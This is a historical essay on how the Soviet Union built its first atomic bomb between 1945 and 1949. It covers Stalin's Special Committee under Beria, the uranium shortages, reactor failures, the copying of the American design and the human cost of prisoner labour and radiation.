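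Meyer and Schwarz have good evidence for an earlier estimate, but the bargaining story is hard to believe. A month before, when a colleague wondered whether there were microphones, Heisenberg laughed at the idea. Meyer and Schwarz also concede that they have no hard evidence that he had worked out the theory of an explosive chain reaction during the war. He had probably come across a figure of about the right size without deriving it properly. *Heisenberg's 1939 reactor theory, Serber's 1943 Los Alamos Primer* (McCauley, 2024) shows that physicists are still arguing about it.

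Whichever side is right, Heisenberg knew more than that a bomb worked. He had thought about chain reactions for nearly six years, and the news that an aircraft had carried the bomb ruled out the figure of 13 tons. He also had a week of newspapers. By 13 August even a provincial New Zealand paper, the Manawatu Times, was explaining the physics of chain reactions in *Story of Scientists' Great Achievement* (1945).

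The critical-mass calculation was also a small part of what a state needed to build a bomb. British and Soviet physicists had estimated the critical mass in kilograms years earlier, so they did not need news of Hiroshima to prompt the calculation Heisenberg made at Farm Hall.

The internees had much more trouble with the industrial side. They were good physicists and knew that a bomb worked, but they guessed only part of the American program. Paul Harteck, a physical chemist, proposed that the Americans had used a hundred thousand mass spectrographs, instruments that sort atoms by weight, each producing a milligram of uranium-235 a day. That was close to one of the real methods. Karl Wirtz, a specialist in isotope separation, suggested diffusion, which was another, but he thought it unlikely that the Americans had made bomb material in reactors. On 7 August Heisenberg still hoped that Germany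 was ahead in reactors and that there might be money in its expertise. The plutonium in the bomb dropped on Nagasaki two days later came from the Hanford reactors.

The conversations also suggest why proof matters to scientists who have to ask a government for money. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 he and his colleagues would not have had the "moral courage" to recommend employing 120,000 men. Erich Bagge, one of the younger physicists, said that if Germany had spent ten billion marks on the bomb and failed, all the physicists would have lost their heads. After Hiroshima, a scientist could recommend the same expense with much less fear of being wrong. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's protégé, had argued at dinner, before he believed the news, that if the Allies knew a bomb was easy, they must know that the Germans would soon find out how to make one. The mathematician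 Norbert Wiener later made a similar argument about the limits of atomic secrecy.

The internees' explanations of their failure should be treated with more caution than their calculations. Within days some of them were claiming that they had never wanted to build a bomb, a claim that Bernstein and Cassidy reject. They also did not speak for all German scientists. Wellerstein, in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013), notes that not everyone joined in the recorded discussion and that the German project had shared information badly. The British transcribed and translated only the conversations they considered useful for intelligence.

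Late on 6 August, Heisenberg told Hahn he would like to know what Stalin was thinking that evening. He believed that Soviet physicists such as Lev Landau could build a bomb too, because "the whole thing is the method of separating isotopes." Hahn replied that the Americans were vastly superior at this. On 12 August, readers of the Smyth Report could learn which methods the Americans had used, and on 20 August Stalin created the Special Committee.

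## August 1945 to January 1946: Stalin's Special Committee under Beria

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and five days after Japan announced its surrender, Stalin signed decree 9887 of the State Defense Committee (GKO), which he chaired. The decree created a special committee for the atomic project, with its own money and factories and the power to give orders to the rest of the Soviet state. Kurchatov had proposed such a committee in 1942.

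### The decree, clause by clause

Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945) is a full English translation of the decree's thirteen clauses. In clause 1 Stalin appointed nine men to the Special Committee, only two of them scientists. The economist Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, describes what most of them were there to do:

| Member | Position | What he brought |
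|---|---|---|
| Lavrentiy Beria (chairman) | Head of internal affairs (the NKVD) | Intelligence, prison labor, experience of arms production |
| Georgy Malenkov | Secretary of the Communist Party's Central Committee | The cooperation of party officials |
| Nikolai Voznesensky | Head of the State Planning Committee | First place in economic plans |
| Boris Vannikov | Commissar of munitions | Experience of running defense factories |
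| Avraami Zavenyagin | Deputy head of the NKVD | Experience of building mines and smelters in the Arctic |
| Igor Kurchatov | Scientific leader of the project | Knowledge of the physics and of the stolen papers |
| Pyotr Kapitsa | Director of the Institute of Physical Problems | A world reputation in physics |
| Vasily Makhnev | NKVD general | The committee's secretary |
| Mikhail Pervukhin | Deputy head of the government | Experience of supervising the wartime project |

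Clause 2 put the committee in charge of everything from laboratory research to "the development and production of an atomic bomb." In September 1942 Stalin had asked only whether a bomb was possible. The committee also had to find uranium at home and "in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, and other countries." Some phrases in the original are handwritten, and Shamberg suspects this is because the leaders did not trust their typists.

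Clause 3 created a Technical Council to examine research plans and plant designs before the committee considered them. Eight of its eleven members were academics, including Kurchatov, Kapitsa, Ioffe and Khariton, but Vannikov chaired the council, which could only advise.

Stalin set up the First Chief Directorate ("First Main Directorate" in the translation) to run the institutes and factories (clause 4). He put Vannikov in charge and released him from the munitions ministry (clause 10). Vannikov's deputies included a planning official, a uranium-mining manager, a chemical-industry manager and a counterintelligence general who handled secrecy.

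Clauses 5 to 9 dealt with authority and money. The Special Committee sent its plans straight to Stalin for approval, and its orders bound every other government agency. It also decided how much money, labor and material the First Chief Directorate needed, and the State Planning Committee had to enter those amounts in the national plan as "special expenditures." The planning agency also had a new department whose only job was to help the project. During the war, by contrast, the project had struggled to get even ten skilled workers. Unlike other organizations, the First Chief Directorate did not have to register its staff with the financial authorities.

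In clause 11 Stalin forbade anyone to interfere with the First Chief Directorate, or even to "demand information about its work," without the State Defense Committee's permission. In clause 12 he gave the Special Committee ten days to recommend which institutes and factories it should take over. It soon had Kurchatov's laboratory, a munitions plant near Moscow and an NKVD uranium-mining enterprise in Tajikistan.

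Only five men received the whole text. Pervukhin, a committee member, received just two clauses, and Kurchatov and Kapitsa are not on the distribution list.

### Clause 13 and the search for more intelligence

In the last clause, Stalin instructed Beria to organize foreign intelligence work to obtain "more complete technical and economic information about the uranium industry and about atomic bombs." He also gave Beria control of all intelligence work on the subject, including the army's.

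So Stalin still wanted to know how to build a bomb, even though he had just received proof that one worked. Fuchs and Hall had mostly supplied design knowledge, and he may have thought industrial knowledge was missing, since the clause begins with the uranium industry and covers its economics as well as its technology. He clearly did not think that knowing a bomb was possible would be enough. This does not show that he valued stolen information above proof, because spying was cheap compared with building plants, and any government in a hurry would have wanted more of it.

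On 28 September the Special Committee set up Bureau No. 2 to translate incoming documents and study foreign laboratories and companies working on atomic energy. The spymaster Pavel Sudoplatov ran it, and one of his deputies was Naum Eitingon, who had organized the murder of Leon Trotsky in Mexico. In November Beria (1945), in *Beria's Cover Memo to Stalin on Niels Bohr*, reported sending a group to Denmark under the pretense of looking for equipment. Bohr had worked on the American bomb and was back at his institute in Copenhagen, and Beria described him to Stalin as a firm supporter of the international exchange of scientific results.

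### Why Stalin acted

Stalin did not give his reasons in the decree, so historians infer them from his conversations, memoirs and what he did next. David Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that he sees three reasons for the decree: the bomb worked, it was more destructive than Soviet leaders had expected, and Stalin feared that the Americans would use it to shape the postwar settlement.

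The best contemporary evidence of Stalin's view of the bomb is an American record of his talk with Averell Harriman, the US ambassador, on 8 August. The Open University's *How did the USSR react to the bombing of Hiroshima?* reprints it. Stalin said Soviet scientists considered the bomb a very difficult problem and had tried to make one and failed. He said the Germans had apparently got no results either, and that Hitler would never have surrendered if they had. He agreed with Harriman that the bomb could mean the end of war and aggressors, but added that the secret would have to be well kept.

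Stalin had good reason to play down his own project to an American. He also claimed that Britain had made no progress, although his spies had obtained the British report. Still, his remarks are consistent with someone who had often heard that a bomb was difficult and now accepted that it could decide a war.

In PBS's *Interview Transcript Sergei Kapitsa*, Kapitsa, the son of the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, agreed that people in Moscow knew at once that a bomb could be built. He called this "the great secret," much like the scientists who called feasibility the biggest secret. He said that "the real kick" for the Soviet effort came after the bomb went off. But he was a teenager in 1945 and was speaking decades later, and he also said that the government had earlier lacked the resources.

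There is more concrete evidence that the size of the explosion surprised Moscow. Merkulov's July message had given an expected force of 5,000 tons of TNT, but Truman announced more than 20,000. Stalin learned the details of the damage more slowly, and he signed the decree without the compilation of eyewitness descriptions and Japanese press reports that the Soviet embassy in Tokyo made in September. Part of the compilation appears in Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Atomic Bomb* (1945), with a note of 22 November directing it to Stalin, Beria and others.

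The three Soviet memoirs of Potsdam, written long afterwards, are evidence that Stalin feared American pressure. His behavior supports them. He began to demobilize his army in mid-1945 and continued through 1947, which he would hardly have done if he had expected an American attack. A 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books quotes his conclusion that the immediate threat Stalin saw was "not military, but the threat of atomic diplomacy." Shamberg thinks Stalin also feared a nuclear strike, but he cites no document for it, and the demobilization is evidence against it. The fear of pressure was reasonable, since according to Holloway, Secretary of State Byrnes hoped to use the bomb as a political instrument against the Soviet Union.

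A more dramatic quotation is much weaker evidence. Stalin supposedly told Beria and the scientists, "Hiroshima has shaken the whole world. The balance has been destroyed." *ヒロシマ。ベリヤの核開発* ("Hiroshima: Beria's nuclear development," 2007), a blog post, reproduces the words in an English extract from a popular account. The extract cites no record from 1945. Stalin may well have said something similar, since the idea fits the memoirs, but the quotation should not count as independent evidence for his motives.

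Claims that Stalin reacted almost at once also need care. PBS's *Russian Politicians, Officials and Administrators* dates Beria's appointment to 7 August, the day after Hiroshima, but the decree came on 20 August, and Beria had been in charge of the project since December 1944. The 1995 reviewer had met a Russian historian who claimed to have overheard Stalin at Potsdam ordering faster work, but gave the story little weight because the historian's book was full of errors.

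Historians may also have concentrated too much on Stalin. An academic review, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, objects that Holloway attributes every important decision to Stalin and neglects the politics around him. The reviewer emphasizes Beria, who directed the atomic espionage from the start. Beria certainly gained from the decree. According to Kozhevnikov (1991), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, it let him direct industry as well as intelligence, and he was soon perhaps the fourth most powerful man in the country. Beria's ambition may help explain the committee's wide powers, but it does not explain why Stalin created the committee in August, since Beria had been just as ambitious in May.

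It is hard to separate the effect on Stalin of proof that a bomb worked from that of his fear of American pressure. He had known for years that the Americans were working on a bomb. If he had been confident that they would succeed, he could have foreseen the pressure and started his own crash program earlier. His delay suggests that he needed the proof. But the United States had been his ally against Germany, so he had less reason to worry about American pressure until the two countries began arguing over the peace. The end of the war also gave him more labor and materials to reassign. Fear had been enough to start the American crash program in 1942, and it might eventually have been enough for Stalin too. Most likely, fear made him want a bomb quickly, and the proof convinced him that his ruined country could spend so much on one without the risk of getting nothing.

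### Kapitsa's case for a Soviet route

Kapitsa lasted four months on the Special Committee. He had worked at Cambridge under the physicist Ernest Rutherford for thirteen years, until 1934, when the Soviet government refused to let him return after a visit home. During the war he had run a government agency for producing industrial oxygen, and when officials got in his way he wrote to Stalin.

Kapitsa wrote to Stalin again on 3 October 1945, after quarreling with Beria over who should be Kapitsa's deputy at the oxygen agency. Beria wanted to appoint one of Kapitsa's fiercest critics. Kapitsa told Stalin that a patriarch had once stood beside the emperor, and that the country would sooner or later have to give scientists the same rank. He added that men like Beria should start learning to respect scientists in the meantime. He asked to leave the atomic project, but Stalin did not reply.

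On 25 November Kapitsa wrote to Stalin again, this time about how Beria was running the bomb project. He described Beria as energetic, quick to see what mattered and interested in science, but complained that Beria, Malenkov and Voznesensky behaved "like supermen" in the committee. Beria held the conductor's baton, he wrote, but a conductor also had to understand the score. Kapitsa had offered to teach him physics, without success. He proposed requiring a scientist's signature on officials' orders, and in a postscript he asked Stalin to show Beria the letter, since it was useful criticism and not a denunciation.

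Kapitsa also thought the project was following the American path without much imagination, and that the Soviet Union should look for a quicker and cheaper one. He wanted a two-year plan, one direction and one commander. Kozhevnikov explains that Kurchatov's program did almost the opposite, pursuing two kinds of reactor, both bomb materials and every known enrichment method at the same time. Its managers sometimes gave similar tasks to two groups and compared the results. Kapitsa considered this a waste of scarce people and materials.

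Kapitsa had a point, because a state that copies a rival can copy its mistakes, such as the American decision to drop the centrifuge. But the Smyth Report and the stolen papers gave Kurchatov good reason to trust the American route. A new Soviet route might have been cheaper, but it would have brought back much of the uncertainty the Americans had already resolved. Kurchatov could show the stolen papers to almost no one, so Kapitsa may not have known how much detailed information Kurchatov had about the route he was criticizing.

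Stalin released Kapitsa from the Special Committee and its Technical Council in December. Beria spread a rumor that Kapitsa was unpatriotic and did not want to work on the bomb, and some people in the West took this supposed refusal as a moral stand against nuclear weapons. Holloway, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1990, found no evidence of such a stand in Kapitsa's letters. Kapitsa objected to Beria's management and to copying the Americans, but not to a Soviet bomb.

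Kozhevnikov suggests that Kapitsa's offers to resign were partly rhetoric, because he wanted to run the project himself. Kapitsa complained that he felt responsible for the whole project but had no power to do it his way. He also advised Stalin to judge leaders by what they had already accomplished, an argument often used against Kurchatov. Kapitsa's son Sergei also described his father and Beria as rivals. Kozhevnikov's reading is plausible, but Kapitsa could have wanted more power and still been right about how to run the project.

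According to Holloway, Beria asked permission to arrest Kapitsa, and Stalin answered, "I will remove him for you, but don't you touch him." A commission then condemned Kapitsa's method of making oxygen, and in August 1946 Stalin dismissed Kapitsa from his own institute. Kapitsa continued his research in a small laboratory at his country house.

### Stalin's instructions to Kurchatov

On the evening of 25 January 1946 Stalin met Kurchatov for an hour, with Molotov and Beria present, and in effect rejected Kapitsa's advice. According to Kurchatov's own record, available in English as *Notes on the discussion between I.V. Kurchatov* (1946), Stalin told him that small-scale work was a waste of time and effort. Kurchatov should work broadly, "on a Russian scale," without looking for cheap ways to do it, and the state would give him all the help it could.

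Two translations of Stalin's next instruction contradict each other. In one, he wanted the work done quickly and crudely, without polish. In the other, *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (1946), he says that it is *not* necessary to work quickly and in crude forms. The first is almost certainly right, because it includes Stalin's explanation, omitted from the second, that great inventions such as the steam locomotive were crude at first.

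Stalin partly agreed with Kapitsa about concentrating resources. He wanted a decisive investment, but "in the basic directions." He also wanted Kurchatov to make the fullest use of German people, equipment and factories, and to write down whatever else would speed up the work.

About 25 million Soviet people were homeless, but Stalin offered the scientists generous rewards. He said they were so modest that they never noticed how badly they lived. The state had suffered greatly, he said, but it could still let several thousand people live very well, with country houses and cars. PBS quotes a similar, undated remark to Kurchatov: "Ask for anything you like. You will not be turned down."

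In the same hour Stalin and his colleagues also asked about Ioffe, Alikhanov, Kapitsa and the physicist Sergei Vavilov, and someone questioned whether they were working for the good of the motherland. Three of the four had been on the Technical Council in August 1945.

The notes are much better evidence than the memoirs because Kurchatov wrote them at the time. The published text has gaps, though, and he may have expected someone to read the notes, since he began with Stalin's great love for Russia and for Lenin. Even so, they show how far Stalin had moved from his wartime caution, since he was now telling his chief scientist not to save money.

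### What Beria's control added and cost

Beria could make other people treat the bomb as urgent. Kurchatov had been openly dissatisfied with Molotov's earlier leadership of the project. Under Beria, the Special Committee regularly called in ministers to report on their work for the project, and it did not accept excuses. Khariton, who later designed the bomb, wrote with his colleague Yuri Smirnov that Beria personified evil in the country's modern history, but was also a first-class manager who could bring any job to its conclusion. Beria often visited the sites, found out what people lacked and supplied it. He also punished officials he considered negligent, whatever their rank.

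Unlike any American manager, Beria could use prisoners from the labor camps. They built plants and laboratories and did many of the most dangerous jobs. Beria formally gave up the internal affairs ministry in January 1946, but men loyal to him ran the police, and the supply of prisoners continued. The 1995 review quotes Holloway as saying that very few of the prisoners who mined uranium went free, even after serving their sentences.

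Secrecy was easier to enforce under a police chief, and the secrecy seems to have worked. TIME reported rumors from Russia that Stalin had ordered Lazar Kaganovich, the head of heavy industry, to build a bomb in two years and a defense against it in six months. Kaganovich was not on the committee. The magazine also repeated a story that Russian "infra-cosmic" rays could explode an atomic bomb from twelve miles away. In March 1946 Vannikov also became minister of agricultural machinery, and his ministry took over munitions plants that were useful to the atomic project.

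Fear helped Beria get results, but it was a poor basis for working with scientists. Everyone on the project knew that he could send them to a camp. Secret policemen known as "Beria's representatives" served as a kind of deputy director in every nuclear plant. At a dinner in the late 1940s, one of them told Khariton that he received many letters denouncing Khariton but believed none of them. Scientists could decline to join the project, though objecting in public would have been dangerous. Andrei Sakharov, later the best-known Soviet dissident, refused more than once before he began work on the hydrogen bomb.

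Beria did not trust the scientists and did not know enough physics to check what they told him. When he saw the first Soviet reactor running in December 1946, he asked whether that was all. He wanted to go closer, and became more suspicious when Kurchatov told him it was too dangerous. On another visit, the physicist Anatoly Aleksandrov showed him some plutonium, and Beria asked how he could know what it was. Aleksandrov told him to feel how warm it was. Beria replied that Aleksandrov could have heated it. Aleksandrov invited him to stay all night and see that it did not cool down, and Beria left.

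Scientists told these stories afterwards and may have embellished them, but the stories are consistent with Shamberg's judgment that high officials often distrusted the physicists' advice. That distrust also gave the physicists a reason to prefer the American design, which the Americans had already shown to work. If a new design failed, the physicists would have to explain the failure to Beria.

The best-known story about Beria's management is unproven. He supposedly drew up a list of punishments in case the first bomb failed, then used it to hand out honors when the bomb worked. In this story, those he would have had shot became Heroes of Socialist Labor, the highest civilian honor, and those who would have received the longest prison terms got the lesser Order of Lenin. PBS repeats the part about the honors as hearsay, while the 1995 reviewer states as fact that Stalin and Beria had a list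 of scientists to arrest. Holloway says nobody has found such a list, and he doubts it existed. He thinks the scientists told the story because they believed their fate depended on the test.

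## 1946 to 1949: what set the pace of the Soviet bomb

The decree of August 1945 let Beria take labor, factories and money from the rest of the economy, but almost no uranium was available. The uranium shortage set the pace of the project for about two years. After that, the pace depended on how quickly a single reactor in the Urals could turn uranium into plutonium. The weapon designers missed their deadlines too, but they solved their problems before they had any plutonium for a bomb.

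### The search for uranium

In 1945 Groves controlled nearly all the world's known uranium through an Anglo-American purchasing agency, the Combined Development Trust. Most of it came from the Belgian Congo, according to Gordin. The Soviet Union knew of some deposits in Central Asia, where prospectors had found a radium mine in the late nineteenth century. Mellor (2021), in *Soviet uranium boosters*, traces the Soviet bomb back to that mine, since radium occurs in uranium ore. But the Soviet government did not decide to mine uranium until November 1942, and in April 1945 the mines had 565 workers, by Shamberg's account. Donkeys, and sometimes camels, carried the ore out of the Pamir Mountains.

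Kurchatov wanted 200 tons of pure uranium metal, 50 for an experimental reactor and 150 for a production reactor, which would make plutonium. Zhores Medvedev writes in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* that it took about 2,000 tons of ore to make one ton of concentrate, which was 40% uranium, and that a donkey could carry 75 to 100 kilograms. At that capacity, the ore for one ton of concentrate made at least 20,000 donkey loads.

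The first large batch of uranium came from Germany. In May 1945 the physicists Khariton and Isaak Kikoin went there with a Soviet search party and found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. The Germans had taken part of it from occupied Belgium. David Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that, according to Khariton, Kurchatov thought the find saved a year on the first reactor.

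Groves had tried to prevent such finds. On his orders, bombers attacked a plant north of Berlin that made uranium metal. American troops also entered an area assigned to the Soviet Union and took away 1,000 tons of uranium oxide, enough to fill both of Kurchatov's reactors several times. But Nikolaus Riehl, a German specialist in making uranium metal, went to the Soviet Union and helped set up production near Moscow. He later became the only German to be named a Hero of Socialist Labor.

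In 1946 the Soviet Union discovered very large uranium deposits in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in its zone of Germany. Mines there and in Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland soon produced far more than those in Central Asia. The table uses Shamberg's figures for the uranium contained in ore and concentrate. The Central Asian figure for 1946 is an estimate based on the 35,000 tons of ore processed that year and the 1947 yield.

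| Year | Central Asia (tons) | Eastern Europe (tons) | Eastern European share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | about 13 | 60 | 82% |
| 1947 | 66 | 209 | 76% |
| 1948 | 136 | 447 | 77% |
| 1949 | 200 | 979 | 83% |
| 1950 | 258 | 1,623 | 86% |

Medvedev takes the 66 tons for 1947 to be the weight of the concentrate, which would have yielded only about 25 tons of metal. The difference hardly changes the total, because so much of the uranium came from Eastern Europe. He also writes that imports stopped being decisive in 1950, but by Shamberg's figures they supplied at least as large a share that year as in any earlier year.

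Kurchatov's estimate that the German oxide saved a year is plausible. Eastern European mines produced about enough uranium in 1946 for the experimental reactor, but the ore arrived over the year and still needed refining. Without the German oxide, he would probably have had to wait until 1947. The oxide may not have brought the bomb forward by a year, though, because the production reactor needed three times as much uranium and a new industrial site.

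The Anglo-American ore monopoly therefore delayed the Soviet bomb but did not stop it. The Franck committee had been right that a monopoly would fail, though most of the ore came from countries the Red Army had occupied rather than from the Soviet Union.

### The experimental reactor

Kurchatov built his first reactor, F-1, at his Moscow laboratory. It held 45 tons of uranium and about 400 tons of graphite, which slows neutrons so that they split uranium nuclei more readily. Both materials had to be extremely pure. The Moscow Electrode Plant had to change its process and replace all its equipment before it could make pure enough graphite, and the uranium plant took from June to November 1946 to produce the metal.

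On 25 December 1946 Kurchatov started the F-1 reactor and achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction on the European continent, four years after Fermi's in Chicago. Pervukhin, who had supervised the wartime project, recalled that this gave everyone working on the problem confidence and that the work went faster afterwards. Hiroshima had proved that a bomb was possible, but the Soviets needed a success of their own to show that their graphite and uranium were pure enough and that their engineers were on the right track.

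Stalin kept this success secret. According to Shamberg, he did not want foreign intelligence to find out that the Soviet Union could now make plutonium.

### The production reactor

Kurchatov had work on the production reactor's design start in March 1946, nine months before F-1 ran. He chose plutonium for the first bomb partly to save uranium. A reactor reduces the uranium-235 in its fuel only from 0.71% to 0.69%, according to Medvedev, so an enrichment plant can still process the spent fuel.

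A reactor that used heavy water instead of graphite would have needed 10 to 15 times less uranium. The Special Committee's scientists set up a laboratory to work on heavy-water reactors in December 1945 under the physicist Abram Alikhanov, but it did not finish its first experimental reactor until April 1949. The project had to go ahead with graphite and find the extra uranium.

Construction began in 1946 at Chelyabinsk-40, a secret site near Kyshtym in the Urals. Besides the production reactor, the site needed a chemical plant to extract the plutonium and another plant to turn it into metal parts. By the end of 1947 the mines had produced about 350 tons of uranium in ore and concentrate, more than twice what the reactor needed. But factories still had to turn the uranium into pure metal, and workers had to finish the reactor. The reactor started in June 1948 and reached its full power of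 100 megawatts on 22 June. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's history of the Soviet project, the reactor did not work satisfactorily until the fall.

The reactor soon failed. It held about 39,000 small uranium cylinders, each in a thin aluminum casing, inside 1,124 aluminum tubes that ran through the graphite. Water flowed through the tubes to cool the uranium. Nobody had run long tests of how aluminum behaved under such heat and radiation. The tubes corroded and leaked, and water soaked into the graphite, which had to stay dry. The managers shut the reactor down on 20 January 1949.

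As Medvedev tells it, they had two choices. They could drop the uranium into a pool of water beneath the reactor, as the designers had intended, and send it for processing. This was safe, but it would have damaged many of the casings, and there was not enough fresh uranium to refill the reactor. Nobody knew whether the old load contained enough plutonium for even one bomb. The other choice was to pull the cylinders out through the top, sort them by hand and put the undamaged ones back. The cylinders were so radioactive that the workers were certain to receive dangerous doses.

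Beria, Vannikov, Zavenyagin and Kurchatov chose to save the uranium. The unloading took 39 days, with six-hour shifts around the clock. Efim Slavsky, the chief engineer, wrote that all the men at the site took part, including thousands of prisoners. Kurchatov went into the reactor hall to show how to recognize damaged cylinders. Slavsky thought Kurchatov would have died if he had stayed until the sorting was finished. Kurchatov died in 1960, at 57, and Medvedev believes the radiation shortened his life.

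Uranium was still scarce in January 1949, although by Shamberg's figures the mines had produced nearly 600 tons the year before. Most likely, the metal plants could not turn ore into pure, finished cylinders fast enough and had replaced the mines as the bottleneck.

Sources disagree about the length of the shutdown. Holloway said in 2018 that the reactor closed for a year, but Shamberg dates its restart to the end of March, after about ten weeks. Shamberg's date fits the 39 days of unloading, while a year's closure would have lasted beyond the first bomb test. Holloway may have been referring to all the difficulties of the reactor's first year.

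Extracting the plutonium was slow too. Workers dissolved the irradiated uranium in acid and recovered only 0.01% of its weight as plutonium, so a full load of 150 tons yielded about 15 kilograms. Each ton of uranium required 11.6 tons of nitric acid and 11 tons of sodium acetate. The chemical plant delivered its first product to the metal plant on 26 February 1949. The first piece of plutonium metal, made on 14 April, weighed 8.7 grams. In early August the metal plant finished the two hemispheres for the bomb, which exploded before the end of the month.

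### The enrichment plant

Holloway thinks the first Soviet bomb would have been the simpler uranium type if the project had been able to enrich uranium in time. But the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

The Soviet project did not lack information about gaseous diffusion, in which uranium gas passes repeatedly through porous barriers and the lighter uranium-235 gets through slightly faster. Kurchatov had reviewed 29 American reports on the method in July 1943. The Smyth Report then publicly confirmed that the Americans had made it work, and Shamberg writes that the Soviet project therefore adopted it as its main enrichment method.

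The engineers knew which method to use, but not how to build the barriers or keep thousands of machines running together. Construction of the plant began in December 1945 at Verkhne-Neivinsk in the Urals. When the first of its 6,260 machines started in 1948, they kept breaking down, and so much gas decomposed on the way that almost no enriched uranium reached the end. Kikoin, who was in charge of the science, called in some of the German specialists working in the Soviet Union. They inspected the plant for two days and said its size and quality astonished them, but they had no solution.

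Then Beria visited and told the managers that the country had given them everything they had asked for. He gave them three months to finish. If they failed, they should "prepare rusks," the dried bread that people took to prison. He also arranged for leading chemists to help. The engineers replaced some of the machines, fitted new motors and built a workshop to supply dry air. Even then the plant could enrich uranium to only 75%, and the planned bomb needed 94%. A second plant, with a 6,000-ton electromagnet, had to finish the enrichment.

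The enrichment plant is strong evidence that knowing the successful route does not solve most of a rival's problem. The Soviet engineers knew the route before construction started and still needed about five years to get bomb material from it. Knowing that Oak Ridge had succeeded may still have helped, because it gave Beria good reason to keep paying for a plant that did not yet work.

### KB-11 and the American design

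In April 1946 the Soviet government founded a weapons laboratory called KB-11 in the small town of Sarov, about 250 miles from Moscow according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Stalin had wanted it near the capital, but at least 400 kilometers (about 250 miles) away. Khariton became chief designer, and Pavel Zernov, a deputy minister, became director.

The detailed orders for the laboratory, KB-11, are in the Wilson Center's *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946), a translation of a decree that Stalin signed on 21 June. In the decree's code, the bomb is a "jet engine," plutonium is "heavy fuel" and the detonators are "spark plugs." KB-11 had to prepare a plutonium bomb for testing by 1 January 1948 and a uranium bomb by 1 June. The Interior Ministry could start building before anyone had approved designs or cost estimates, and would be reimbursed for whatever it spent.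 The decree also assigned the laboratory 1,200 meters of carpet and $5,000 for foreign books and journals.

Khariton and Kurchatov decided that the first plutonium bomb, RDS-1, would copy the American design Fuchs had supplied. Khariton kept this secret until 1992, when he told a Russian newspaper that the bomb had been a replica and that any other choice would have been "inadmissible" at the time. He told Holloway that they copied the design because they were under pressure to build the bomb quickly.

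Copying still took a lot of work. The designers could not be sure that the stolen description was genuine, so they had to check it with experiments and calculations. They did not settle the mass of the plutonium charge until July 1948. Holloway doubts that RDS-1 was an exact copy, because reproducing every detail would have cost more. Most of the people working on the bomb did not know they were following an American design. Khariton and Kurchatov gave them general instructions, and the workers justified each choice for themselves. Some were shocked to learn the truth in the 1990s.

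In February 1948, with the first deadline already missed, the government admitted that the main parts of the bomb were late because they were new and had run into unexpected technical difficulties. But the delay at KB-11 made little difference, because the production reactor had not started when the plutonium bomb was due, so the designers would have had no plutonium for it. By January 1949 they had solved all the design problems, according to Shamberg. They spent the following months testing while they waited for plutonium.

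### The workforce and the human cost

Official Soviet figures for 1951, which Holloway cites, put more than 600,000 people in the project:

| Work in 1951 | People |
|---|---|
| Uranium mining in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany | 200,000 |
| Uranium prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union | over 100,000 |
| Construction | over 200,000 |
| Weapons laboratory, enrichment, plutonium production and similar work | about 100,000 |

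About half of them were looking for uranium or digging it up. This explains much of the difference from the Manhattan Project, which could buy ore that miners in the Congo had already dug. The figures also date from two years after the first test, when the Soviet Union was expanding production, so they probably overstate how many people it took to build the first bomb.

Many of these people had no choice. In 1945 the secret police sent deported Crimean Tatars and selected prisoners to the Central Asian mines. Medvedev counts 7,210 prisoners among the 18,000 workers there in early 1950. He writes that nearly 50,000 German prisoners of war were working in the East German and Czechoslovak mines in 1948. At Chelyabinsk-40, about 45,000 prisoners and soldiers worked on construction that year. Many of the soldiers had survived German captivity, and the government treated them as suspect because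 of it.

At the enrichment plant, a prisoner who exceeded his daily quota by enough could have that day counted as three days of his sentence. But a prisoner who finished his sentence might still not go free, because he knew where the secret sites were. In August 1948 the authorities released 2,292 prisoners at Sarov. That December the Interior Ministry ordered that 2,000 people who had been freed from work there be sent to a special camp in the far northeast.

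The Soviet state could also draft free specialists. In *Specifics of Staffing of the Soviet Joint Stock Company Wismut*, Mikheev and Bedel (2024) examined letters about recruiting Soviet experts for Wismut, which mined uranium in East Germany. They hypothesize that some experts found ways to avoid the atomic project because its secrecy frightened them.

Radiation harmed both prisoners and free workers. Doctors diagnosed radiation sickness in 2,089 workers while the Urals site was setting up plutonium production. The prisoners and soldiers who built the site are missing from the statistics, and prisoners had no dosimeters. The chemical plant dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River. About 124,000 people lived along the affected stretches, and 28,000 of them received high doses. To preserve secrecy, the authorities let villagers go on using the water for years, and did not resettle about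 8,000 of them until 1955.

Nobody knows how many people died from the 1949 reactor repair. Medvedev says it undoubtedly claimed more victims than the Chernobyl cleanup, but he also says the number remains unknown, so his comparison is a guess.

### The schedule and the test

Kurchatov first promised a bomb for 1947, and Beria later had to tell Stalin that the project could not meet the date. The official deadlines then slipped as follows:

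| | Plutonium bomb | Uranium bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline set in June 1946 | 1 January 1948 | 1 June 1948 |
| Deadline set in February 1948 | 1 March 1949 | 1 December 1949 |
| Actual test | 29 August 1949 | 1951 |

On 1 March 1949, the second deadline for the plutonium bomb, the reactor was still shut down and the metal plant had received its first plutonium product only three days earlier. The test came almost 20 months after the original deadline, but earlier than most American forecasters expected.

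Kurchatov had apparently warned that everything depended on uranium. Boris Chirkov, who ran the Central Asian mines, recalled Stalin telling him that the Soviet Union should have a bomb within about five years and that Kurchatov thought this realistic if he could get the ore. Chirkov may have embellished the story in hindsight, but the history of the reactors supports it. Gordin likewise concludes that the uranium shortage, damaged industry and the needs of the civilian economy slowed the project most. Stalin could overcome these obstacles faster than Groves expected because he was willing to impoverish and imprison people to do it.

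The Americans took 957 days to get from Fermi's first chain reaction to their first bomb test. The Soviet Union took 978 days, three weeks longer, to get from starting its first reactor, F-1, to its first bomb test, even though it knew that a bomb would work and had a tested design to copy. Without that knowledge it might have taken considerably longer, because it was much poorer than the United States and had just lost tens of millions of people.

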